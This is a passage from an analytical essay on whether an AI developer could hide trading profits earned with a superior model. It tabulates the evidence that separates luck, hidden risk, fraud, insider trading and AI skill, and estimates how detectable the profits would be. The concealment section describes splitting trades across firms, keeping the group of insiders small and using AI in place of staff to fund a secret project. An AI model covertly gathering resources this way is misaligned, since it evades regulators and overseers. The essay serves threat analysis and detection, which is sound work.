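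The SEC's recent priorities don't suggest a revival. Debevoise's *SEC’s Enforcement Division Issues 2025 Report That Shuns Knuckleballs* (2026) notes that enforcement actions fell significantly in the 2025 fiscal year, from what was already a ten-year low. The SEC did create a new enforcement unit in August 2026, but for fraud in financial reporting (Erroll and Baker, *SEC Enforcement Launches New Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit*, 2026).

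Even a revived Inquiry would probably miss an AI developer that traded only its own money, because it wouldn't report returns to investors. If the developer ran a hedge fund, the Inquiry's computers might well flag the fund, but officials would then find that its trades and assets were real and would have no reason to continue investigating.

### What separates the explanations

The table lists the most useful evidence for each explanation of unusual profits.

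| Explanation | Evidence for it | Who could obtain the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | The advantage disappears as the record gets longer | Anyone who sees the returns |
| Hidden risk | The positions would lose heavily in a rare event | Lenders and auditors |
| Fraud | No independent bank holds the assets, or nobody took the other side of the trades | Auditors and regulators |
| Inside information | Accurate bets before announcements, by someone connected to the companies | Regulators with access to messages and phone records |
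| Manipulation | The trader profits from price movements that its own orders caused | Regulators who can see all the related markets |
| Speed | The profit disappears if the trades happen slightly later | Exchanges and regulators |
| Human skill | The advantage moves with particular people when they change firms | Rivals and former employees |
| Better AI | The profit falls when the firm replaces its model with a weaker one | Only the firm itself |

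Hidden risk is easy to mistake for skill because a fund with hidden risk can pass the luck test. Suppose a fund sells options that insure other investors against a crash. It gains 1% in 99 months out of 100 and loses 99% in the other month, so on average it earns nothing. Yet it has a 55% chance of getting through five years without a loss, and its returns would look even steadier than Madoff's. In February 2018, for example, a group of funds with options strategies lost more than $1 billion, and the SEC accused their managers of misrepresenting the risks, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Settles Charges Against Fund Advisers and Portfolio Managers*. A lender can guard against this by calculating what a client's current positions would lose in a crash.

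Insiders and good forecasters leave different records. An insider might be right on 18 of 20 bets, all on companies where a friend works, while an AI might be right on 58% of 10,000 bets spread across companies, currencies and commodities. Luck can't plausibly explain either record, and inside information can't plausibly explain the AI's, because nobody has sources for so many different bets. A single large bet that an AI made before a takeover is harder to judge. The firm could defend itself by running a saved copy of the model on the data it had on the morning of the trade. If the model recommends the same trade, and the data contain nothing confidential, the firm didn't need a tip. The copy must date from before the takeover, because a later one might have been trained on news of it.

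Speed is simpler to test. An investigator with exact records can recalculate the profits as if every trade had happened a minute later. If a forecast covers the next trading day and the price moves evenly, the delay removes only 1/390 of the edge. A firm that makes its money by reacting first to news would lose almost all of its profit.

### Why AI is hard to single out

After ruling out everything else, an observer still has to distinguish better AI from human skill. Most large trading firms use machine learning, so finding that a firm uses AI explains very little about its profits. The observer needs to know how much of the profit comes from AI that the firm's rivals don't have.

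Suppose a developer earns $12 billion a year from trading and would earn $8 billion with the best publicly available model. Its AI lead is then worth $4 billion a year, and the other $8 billion comes from its data, staff, low trading costs and AI that anyone can use. The developer can measure the value of its lead by running both models on the same days, but an outsider sees only the $12 billion total.

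Outsiders have to rely on weaker signs, such as a small staff or a sudden jump in profits soon after a developer trains a new model. The jump would be more suspicious, but both signs can have other explanations. Quadrature already earns about $35 million per employee without any known AI lead, and Hudson River's quarterly revenue more than quadrupled in a year, apparently because markets became more volatile. Suppose that one in a thousand very profitable trading firms has a secret AI lead, and that such a firm is 20 times as likely as the others to have a jump in profits. An observer who sees a jump should then put the chance of an AI lead at only about 2%.

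People would probably judge the source of the profits more by who earned them than by anything in the trades. If an unknown London firm earned $5 billion, most observers would credit good mathematicians and fast computers, as they did for decades with Medallion. They would immediately suspect AI if an AI laboratory earned the same amount with the same trades. They might even overestimate the AI's advantage by crediting it with profits from experienced traders the laboratory had hired.

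### What concealment costs

A developer could make its trading less visible by dividing it among several companies. If the bets are independent and one company makes a quarter of them, its Sharpe ratio is half that of the whole, so ruling out luck takes four times as long. Anyone who can combine the records, such as a regulator, can calculate the full Sharpe ratio.

Each additional company also needs capital, accounts, tax returns and people to run it. As an illustration, suppose everyone who knows the secret has a 2% chance of revealing it in any given year. With ten such people, the secret has a 55% chance of lasting three years. With fifty, the chance is only 5%. A developer that used AI instead of employees could keep the group small, but banks, auditors and tax authorities would still need a person to deal with.

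Secrecy can also create a legal problem where none existed. Predicting prices well and declining to explain how are both lawful, but lying to a bank about the size of a position is fraud, and Bill Hwang of Archegos was convicted of it. Khuzami told the House Financial Services Committee that the SEC was preparing to pay people for useful information about violations of securities law. An employee might earn a lot this way by reporting lies to lenders, but would earn nothing for reporting lawful trading.

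### Small and large hidden profits

The luck test depends on the Sharpe ratio, not the dollar amount, so an account that earns $1 million a year can provide as much statistical evidence as one that earns $1 billion. But more people have a reason to examine the larger account.

A developer could probably hide a profit of $100 million a year for a long time. Many trading firms earn that much, so nobody would look for a special explanation. But it would change very little, because the secret project in the forum post would cost at least $10 billion, or a hundred years of such profits.

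A profit of $10 billion a year could pay for such a project and give its owner real power over the direction of AI. It would also make the owner one of the most profitable traders in the world, owing $2.5 billion a year in tax at a 25% rate. The owner would then have to spend the money on chips, electricity and buildings. An unknown trading firm that suddenly ordered billions of dollars of chips would surprise its suppliers.

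An established AI developer already buys these things, so its spending would attract less attention. But its accounts would include $10 billion of income that had not come from customers, and its investors would want to know the source.
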